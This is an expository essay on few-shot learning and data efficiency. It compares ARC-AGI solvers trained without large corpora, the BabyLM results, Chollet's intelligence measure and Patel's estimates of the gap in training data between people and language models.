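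For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made hidden games that share few mechanics with the public ones, and they are also harder. It published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. Practice on the public games should therefore help less, and the Duke harness's failure to transfer suggests that it does. But a company could generate thousands of games with varied rules and train on those. Outsiders can't rule this out for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals, because the companies don't publish their training data.

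If Astra had practised on many games and then learned a hidden one in fewer moves than a person, it would still have learned that game's rules from its own experience. This is ordinary meta-learning, as with DeepMind's AdA. Astra would have used a skill from its training to learn specific rules that were not in its training data.

The foundation wanted to measure something more demanding. It compares its ideal test-taker to a person who walks into the testing centre without knowing that such games exist. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning is limited by what a model already knows, while human reasoning is not. The rise to 99.9% within the year counts against the strong form of this claim, because the hidden games require no specialist knowledge and the models now learn them efficiently. The rise is still consistent with a weaker claim, that models learn new things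 quickly only in domains where developers can generate practice tasks and check the answers automatically, which is possible for small grid games but not for learning to speak Kalamang.

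## How far can systems get without a large corpus?

If few-shot ability came only from earlier exposure to similar material, systems that never trained on a large corpus should fail at few-shot tasks. Several of the systems researchers have built without one do well. But each relies on something else in place of the corpus, and it is useful to identify what.

### Handwritten characters as programs

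Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) in *Science* in 2015. BPL represents a handwritten character as a small program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes and builds each one from a library of common short pen movements. It also sets whether each stroke begins independently or attaches to an earlier one at its start, at its end, or somewhere along its middle. In a "T", for example, the vertical stroke begins halfway along the horizontal one.

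Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, because each run adds some random wobble, as a person's hand does. The probability of an image is then:

P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

The first factor favours programs that resemble real characters. Given a single image, BPL searches for the few programs most likely to have produced it. It classifies a new image by finding the candidate whose programs explain it best. For example, a crooked "T" takes much less extra wobble to produce with the "T" program than with the "L" program.

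On 20-way 1-shot tasks from Omniglot, with all twenty characters from the same alphabet, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) got 3.3% wrong and people got 4.5% wrong. Over 400 questions, that is about 13 mistakes for BPL and 18 for the average person. BPL could also draw new versions of a character after one example, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right only 52% of the time.

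BPL did have some earlier training. It learned its library of movements, and how much people's drawings vary, from 30 other alphabets. These contain 964 characters drawn by 20 people each, or 19,280 drawings. In a 2019 progress report, the same three researchers cut the 30 alphabets to five, and BPL's error rose only to 4.2%. A prototypical network got 13.7% wrong with 30 alphabets and 30.1% with five. (Snell and colleagues' 96.0% accuracy came from an easier test that mixed alphabets, and from more training characters.)

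Most of that gap probably comes from the knowledge built into BPL. It represents characters as pen strokes and was given recordings of real pen movements, while the prototypical network had only images. This design also limits BPL to handwriting. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven too, since adults have decades of experience reading and writing.

### Practising on invented grammars

Anyone who understands "skip" and "jump twice" also understands "skip twice". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot reliably recombine what they have learned in this way. Lake and Marco Baroni replied in *Nature* in 2023 with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC).

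The network was an ordinary small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. In each training episode it got a few examples from an invented language and had to interpret new phrases. Freethink's *Breakthrough AI learns language with “human-like” efficiency* describes such a language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "fep" "repeat three times", so that "dax fep" gives three red circles. If the examples include "dax fep" and "lug" by itself, the network should answer "lug fep" with three blue circles. The meanings changed between episodes, so the network had to work them out from the examples.

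Lake and Baroni then gave the same problems to 25 people, who were right about 80% of the time. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. GPT-4 reached 58% at best, and small changes in wording could lower its score a lot. A current reasoning model would probably do much better, so the comparison with people is the one that still matters.

The network's human-like mistakes are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers put such mistakes into its training answers. These included errors that come from assuming, as people tend to, that each word stands for exactly one circle.

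The ability is also narrow. MLC did very well on standard tests that put a known kind of word into a new combination, but it got every item wrong when answers were longer than those it had practised on or sentences had an unfamiliar structure. According to Freethink, Lake and Baroni say the network can't handle forms of generalisation it hasn't practised. Tim Woydt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very restricted version of the meta-learning setup.

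Here, a program that generates grammars replaced the corpus. The test grammar was new to the network but belonged to the same family as the training grammars. Like TabPFN, the network can infer only the kinds of rules its generator produces.

### ARC puzzles with nothing but the puzzle

Most of the recent attempts to do without a large corpus have been on ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from about three pairs of coloured grids. The purest example is CompressARC, described by Liao and Gu (2025) in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. For each puzzle, it trains a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone, then discards the network.

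The method looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Listing a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours takes 100 × log₂ 10 = 332 bits. Given a rule that predicts every cell with 99% probability, the grid takes only about 1.5 bits. A rule that takes 200 bits to describe therefore shortens the total description from the first grid, while a rule that merely lists the cells never does. The method approximates the search by using gradient descent to minimise a single loss, which adds the length of the rule to the bits needed to correct the remaining errors. The answer is whatever the network fills in once its description is short.

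CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card, according to Chollet and colleagues. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced that benchmark, generally treats scores below 5% as noise. The ARC-AGI-1 result is hard to reconcile with the view that few-shot ability comes entirely from exposure to earlier data, because CompressARC had none. Liao and Gu did build knowledge into the network's design, which treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle as the same puzzle.

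### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and attributed it to a brain-inspired design in which a slow "planner" module directs a fast "worker" module.

The foundation behind the benchmark tested this in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles, which is lower than 41% but far above what an overfitted system would get. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed or removed one component at a time:

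- Replacing the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size cost at most about five points.
- Letting the network revise its answer mattered much more. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this came from revising during training. A network trained with 16 rounds did over 15 points better than one trained without revision, even when both had to answer in a single pass.
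- Altered copies of the puzzles (rotated, flipped or recoloured) were essential, but 300 per puzzle worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used, and 30 came within 4% of the maximum.

HRM had trained on the example pairs of 960 puzzles: 400 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation puzzles themselves, whose answers stayed hidden. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles and trained only on the evaluation puzzles' examples, the model still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its original 41%.

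HRM also receives only one grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's examples. It has to learn in training what rule each code stands for. A new puzzle has no code, so HRM can't attempt it without more training. The 100 semi-private puzzles cost $1.48 each because the run included training as well as testing.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the revision and dropped nearly everything else. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is one two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It holds three things: the question x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z. Each improvement step goes as follows:

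1. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It repeats both stages three times.

Each step uses a two-layer network 3 × 7 = 21 times, equivalent to 42 layers. The network takes up to 16 steps, equivalent to 672 layers, with the same small set of parameters. Training scores the answer after every step, so the network learns to improve its current answer.

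TRM solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones, more than several large language models of the time. A version trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. Making the network deeper lowered that score to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when data is this scarce, but says she has no theory to back this up.

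The amount of data is small. The 960 puzzles have about three pairs each, or some 2,900 pairs in total. Each pair has two grids of at most 900 cells, so the total is at most about 5 million cells. GPT-3's pretraining text was nearly 60,000 times as large. The 1,000 altered copies of each example provide more practice without adding new rules, but they do add human knowledge. A shuffled Sudoku is still valid only because the person who wrote the shuffling program knew which changes the rules allow.

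TRM's count of 7 million parameters leaves out the separate list of 512 numbers it learns for every altered copy of every puzzle. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 copies each, that adds about 490 million learned numbers. The network uses only one list at a time, but the lists hold what it has learned about each particular puzzle.

### Training from scratch in 1.5 hours

That objection comes from Mithil Vakde, who reports his own system in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. It is a plain eight-layer transformer with no recursion. He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card, while TRM took about three days on four data-centre cards. His system scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on the ARC-AGI-2 ones. This suggests that an ordinary network can reach such a score without TRM's repeated revision.

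Two design choices accounted for much of the result. The model encodes each cell's position in three dimensions instead of its place in one long line, and it learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, as TRM does. Removing either choice cut the score to 24%.

Like HRM and TRM, the system trains on the examples of the puzzles it will be tested on, and critics called this "training on test". Vakde answers that the correct outputs were hidden and that a learner is supposed to use the examples. That seems right, since few-shot learning means using a new task's support set. He accepts as partly valid another criticism, that his system learns from all the test puzzles at once, whereas a person gets them one at a time. When he trained a separate network on each puzzle, the score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's.

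His result fills a gap in the HRM analysis by ARC Prize, which had guessed that HRM would also drop to about 21% if it trained on each puzzle alone, but did not have time to check. Across these systems, a puzzle's own three examples seem to add about 20 points. Training on other puzzles adds roughly another 20, and half of that can come from the examples of the other test puzzles.

For comparison, people recruited online solve an average of 77% of the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). The average test-taker scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2, where these small systems still score below 10%.

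### More puzzles, or more training

Since then, scores have risen mostly through longer training and more puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of TRM's size. It also cites 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a related model with twice as many layers and twice as much training. A model card from the company Trelis, *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, reports about 15% on ARC-AGI-2 after doubling TRM's training and adding Re-ARC, a set of extra, program-generated examples for the original training puzzles. Because Trelis made both changes at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

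Pretraining matters more for some designs than for others. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu and colleagues (2026) place each grid on a canvas and treat the puzzle as turning one image into another. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares their system, VARC, with TRM. When both were trained only at test time, without pretraining, TRM performed much worse, while VARC remained competitive. Like BPL's strokes, VARC's image format may supply knowledge that TRM must learn through pretraining.

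The practice also takes a lot of computing. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, puts TRM's full training at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each. The ARC Prize competition allows time for about 15,000 steps of 384 examples, about a hundredth as much training, so an entrant has to do most of the training beforehand on public puzzles.

Faisal reports a much higher ARC-AGI-2 score from the 2026 competition, where a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. The 2025 winner, a pretrained network some 50 times larger, got 24.03% on a different hidden set. Frieder's system, built on a far larger pretrained model, scored 87.22% on the 2026 leaderboard. Faisal doesn't name the smaller model's developer or describe its training data. The data matters because "from scratch" rules out a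 web corpus but allows any number of generated puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues say the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples.

Training on generated puzzles can also make a system depend on a large corpus indirectly. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in under a second of computing each. It trained on a mixture of ARC-style collections and never on web text. But a language model trained on web text generated the puzzles in one of those collections, ARC-Heavy, by varying puzzles made by people.

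### No neural network at all

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which has no parameters to train in the usual sense. AlexNot searches for a program that turns each example input into its output, and prefers programs that are short and make few errors, much as CompressARC prefers short descriptions. Its evolutionary search keeps the better candidates and alters them. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the alterations, so the search doesn't have to try every possible one.

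AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (16 out of 120), nearly twice TRM's score. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of CPU time and cost $0.000035. The main reason for caution is that the people who designed the pattern-matchers could look at the public puzzles while doing so. A result on hidden puzzles is somewhat reassuring, as Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the 2025 winning system and got 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. However, the winning system's own score comes from the other hidden set, so it is uncertain how much AlexNot contributed.

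| System | What takes the place of a corpus | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-2, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle's examples, and symmetries built into the network | 20% | 4% |
| HRM | 960 puzzles' examples, including the test puzzles', and altered copies | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | The same for ARC-AGI-1, with more puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vakde's transformer | Similar puzzles, with fewer altered copies | 44% | 7% |
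| BDH-CQ | Public, private and machine-generated puzzles | 29.5% | |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers and program search | | 13.33% |

The system in the table that uses the most human design has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score. It would also need the most rewriting for a different kind of problem, although Case and Danger have adapted AlexNot to recover equations from short, noisy series of measurements.

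### Language from 10 or 100 million words

Unlike grids and invented grammars, natural language has no compact generator, so the question is how small the corpus can be. The BabyLM Challenge has tested this since 2023. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set two main tracks for the first round, with 10 million and 100 million words of supplied text modelled partly on what children hear. The larger corpus is about 1/3,000 the size of GPT-3's pretraining text.

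One of the main tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In the first round, the winning model trained on 100 million words scored about 85%, level with Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) credits much of the success to an improved network design. Many teams instead tried training on easy text before hard text, as adults are supposed to do with children, but this mostly failed.

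For the second round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, let teams choose their own text within the same word limits. The winner, GPT-BERT, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, it scored about 86% when trained on 100 million words and 81% when trained on 10 million.

Its knowledge of the world was much weaker. On EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell which of two situations makes sense, the 100-million-word version scored under 60%, where chance is 50%. Grammatical patterns recur in nearly every sentence, but a particular fact about the world may appear only once in 100 million words, or never. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts.

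*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also reports that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher. Training on a small corpus can therefore still take a lot of computation, since a model can go over the same text many times. In the track that added images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

BabyLM provides less evidence about few-shot learning than the ARC systems do. BLiMP requires no learning at test time, and the organisers fine-tune each model on labelled examples for the challenge's language-understanding tasks. A model can therefore do well in BabyLM without being able to learn "foo" and "bar" from a prompt.

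## Should earlier data count when a model learns from a few examples?

Two systems can get the same score from the same few examples after very different amounts of earlier training. Some researchers give less credit to the one with more training, because it had less left to learn. Others treat earlier training as part of the system, much as childhood experience is part of an adult, and count only the new examples.

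### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) so that earlier training counts. He worried that developers can give a system skill just by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

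Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skill. Each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula also weights tasks by how much we value them and averages over them. Its main terms are fractions of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains when it starts on the task.
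- Experience is the new, relevant information it gets from practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is what is still missing from the solution, given the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 of those bits and gets 300 from practice, so 600 are missing. System B starts with 600 and gets 200 from practice, so 200 are missing. If both reach the same skill, A's ratio of missing bits to supplied bits is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and B's is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. A is six times as intelligent by this measure, although B would rank higher on a few-shot benchmark because it needed less practice. Starting with more bits lowers B's ratio both by raising the denominator and by leaving less to generalise.

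A language model's pretraining comes before the new task, so it counts as part of the model's priors. But Chollet's formula penalises only knowledge relevant to the task. A trillion words of recipes and court records would add almost nothing to a model's priors for a puzzle about coloured grids, so corpus size is a poor substitute for his measure.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and doing so at the same level of skill. ARC-AGI-3's score, based on the number of moves in a new game, accounts for experience but not priors.

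*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid and that he wanted a useful one.

### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that it isn't clear models have become much better at learning from each example. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

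Ten trillion divided by 200 million is 50,000, and 100 trillion divided by 200 million is 500,000, so Patel's "close to a million fold" is near the top of his range.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that the models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children and at least 1,000 times as much as literate adults. Frank's estimate for children and Patel's for adults look similar partly by coincidence, because Frank used the models of 2023 and Patel uses much larger training runs. The table applies both sets of human figures to the same three corpora, the smallest of which is about the size of the one used to train Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model.

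| Learner | Words | 1 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 170,000 times | 1.7 million times | 17 million times |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 17,000 times | 170,000 times | 1.7 million times |
| Patel's adult | 200 million | 5,000 times | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |
| Literate 20-year-old, upper estimate | 400 million | 2,500 times | 25,000 times | 250,000 times |

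Tokens are a little shorter than words on average, so these ratios are slightly too high, but the error is small compared with the differences between rows. Frank points out that even a child at the low end can learn the rules of a new board game. He also warns that tests may exaggerate the gap, because children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help while models get complex reasoning problems.

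Patel also cites evidence about single skills. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for tasks as narrow as polishing a Word document. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

He also argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, through a public interface. This is weaker evidence, since laboratories publish many of their tricks.

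### Would a much larger model need less data?

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is comparable to a parameter, perhaps larger models would learn as efficiently as people. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to hundreds of training runs in 2022:

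loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when α times the size term, A/N^α, equals β times the data term, B/D^β.

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term is then 0.82 times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. The saving in data is:

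(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a saving of about sevenfold, so Patel's figure of about 10 is roughly right. A model with 20 times as many parameters, to match the synapse count, would cut the data needed by a factor of only four to five.

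Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Even with unlimited parameters, it would have needed about 200 billion tokens to reach the same loss, which is 1,000 times Patel's estimate of what an adult hears and reads.

One could object that the formula adds the two terms as if size and data had separate effects. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, and that raising the sum to a power of 0.31 to 0.45 cut the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. This doesn't change the conclusion about the large model, because the loss stays the same whenever the sum inside the power stays the same. The saving therefore follows the same formula, and their exponents give a saving of between 2.6 and 8.6 times.

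A more serious problem is that the formula is being applied far outside the data it was fitted to. Patel's adult has one word for every 500,000 synapses, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula already fitted badly for five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Those runs had unusually high losses, so they don't suggest that extreme size helps, but nobody knows why the losses were so high.

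The law also describes only one way of training. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard model trained on a billion. The change of method let the group use a tenth of the data, which is less language than a person learns from. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes going much further by training enormous networks at very high learning rates on small, carefully filtered datasets, on the theory that brains learn this way.

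The calculation also covers only pretraining loss, not the number of examples a trained model needs for a new task. Xie and colleagues' larger models, for example, learned better from a prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. The scaling law supports Patel's claim that parameters can't replace the corpus, but it is of little use for predicting how many examples the trained model will need.

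### Evolution and childhood as pretraining

The usual reply to Patel is that people are pretrained too, since evolution shaped the brain before they learned any language. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he answers that the genome takes up only about 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. He overestimates the genome's size, since it has about 3 billion letters and each can be stored in two bits, which makes 0.75 gigabytes.

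This rules out inheriting a vast store of facts, but an efficient way of learning might need very little space. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions for the brain, which then does the equivalent of parameter training during life. Bayesian Program Learning, which has pen strokes built in, shows how much a small amount of prior knowledge can do.

Chollet treats inherited knowledge about objects or numbers as a prior that a fair test should control for, and inherited learning strategies as the intelligence that the test should measure. Pretraining gives a language model both facts and the ability to learn from a prompt, and the two are hard to separate. Chollet admits that the boundary is blurred even in people. A defender of language models could therefore argue that the part of pretraining that teaches a model how to learn shouldn't count against it.

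Childhood supplies far more information than the genome could, so it is a better candidate for pretraining. Knoche, in an online debate about self-driving cars, says that people are "fine-tuned on driving" after nearly two decades of other experience, rather than learning to drive in thirty hours. Patel assumes that a teenager practices for 20 hours. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day add about 93,000 hours, so counting childhood multiplies the total by more than 4,000. Patel says that self-driving cars have still needed at least a thousand times as much data.

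Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much adults rely on earlier experience. People could finish a simple platform game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the visual cues players use to recognize objects and what they do.

Earlier knowledge is just as important in a test of how much people can learn from four examples. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues showed people drawings of four aliens. A made-up word such as "zorp" applied to some of them, and people had to work out what it meant. Four drawings allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of "applies" and "doesn't apply". Half of these are the reverse of the other half, so the drawings can distinguish at most eight features. Eight yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways.

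People worked out 65% of the words on average. When they labelled new aliens, they got all eight features right 40% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for random guessing. One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so people couldn't determine its meaning from the drawings alone. Even so, 23 of 48 people guessed it meant a solid tip on the right antenna, perhaps because the other words described similar details.

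OpenAI's o1, which had trained on language as well as images, labelled 76% of the features correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers built on two image-only networks did no better than chance on six of the eight features. The image networks were at a disadvantage because the researchers reduced each picture to two numbers before classifying it. Still, knowing words such as "solid" and "dashed" plausibly helps a learner guess what a new word might mean.

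Patel's second answer to the pretraining argument is that even if the corpus only helps a model catch up with evolution and childhood, the model should then need little training to learn later skills, but it still needs a lot. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a Hacker News discussion of Patel's essay, argues that in-context learning is the fair comparison, because a model can pick up a new programming language from a few samples in its prompt. In a similar reply, oneill c accepts the million-fold gap but says that it measures "the wrong loop". Three months after the essay, GPT-6 Astra strengthened this argument by learning most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person. Patel's point still holds for skills that a model must keep after the prompt is gone.

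### Sight, conversation and replay

Counting input from all the senses, not just words, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times.

How a person's earlier data compares with a language model's depends heavily on how we convert sight into tokens. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 18 years of waking hours, that is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. If a token of text carries about four bits of information, 100 trillion tokens carry 4 × 10¹⁴ bits, so one eye would supply almost ten times as much as the largest text corpora. Much of the visual data is repetitive, though, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next.

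Patel answers that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. This is good evidence against counting raw bits of sensory data, because sight supplies most of them. Experience of the physical world may still matter, since blind people learn about objects by touching them and hearing about them.

Frank adds that much of a child's language comes from conversations in which the child takes part, and that adults often simplify what they say. A corpus can't respond to a model's errors, even when its text is ordered from easy to hard, an approach that mostly failed in BabyLM.

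People can also go over an experience many times in their heads. Similarly, some reinforcement learning systems learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. One of them, EfficientZero V2 (2024), beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. Replay supplies no new information, so it wouldn't count as experience in Chollet's formula. It would help explain how a learner gets more from the same data, but it takes extra computation, which the formula doesn't include.

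### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and small transformers the same kind of training. The people saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a picture in the middle, and had to choose a digit. The right answer was always three steps clockwise from the picture in the ring that matched the middle one. Nobody told them the rule, so they could either discover it or memorise which digit went with each picture.

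The researchers varied how often the middle pictures repeated, from a group where all 150 training pictures were different to one where a single picture appeared 139 times. The researchers then tested the rule on new pictures, and tested memory with old pictures whose answer was no longer in the ring. Random guessing among the ten digits would give 10% accuracy.

| Training pictures | Learner | New pictures, rule needed | Old pictures, memory needed |
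|---|---|---|---|
| All different | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All different | Transformers | About 100% | About 10% |
| Mostly one picture | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| Mostly one picture | Transformers | About 10% | About 100% |

Mixed training also affected people and transformers similarly. When half of the training was varied and half was repetitive, 34% of people and 62% of transformers did well on both tests. In both, the ability to use the examples on the screen therefore depended on the content of earlier training.

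Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who got the varied pictures first did better on the rule than those who got the repetitive ones first, and both groups remembered the old pictures equally well. The transformers lost whichever skill they had learned first.

The similar results don't mean that people and transformers learn equally efficiently. People had 120 to 150 training trials, while each transformer trained on 640,000 sequences (5,000 steps with batches of 128), over 4,000 times as many. But the transformers started from random parameters, while the people were adults who knew what a picture was and had read instructions saying that the task had a fixed rule.

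### Spreading the cost

Pretraining happens only once, so its data can count as a small amount per use, as with the miniImageNet images. If a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and then handles 10 billion sessions, that is 10,000 training tokens per session. Patel accepts this argument, saying that companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money because a model's training serves everyone who uses it, while a person's education serves one career.

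The argument is strongest for common tasks, which developers can add to the training data. Gathering 1,000 expert examples makes sense for a task that people do a million times a day. For a task that comes up ten times, that is 100 examples per use, and a person who can learn the task from two or three examples is probably cheaper.
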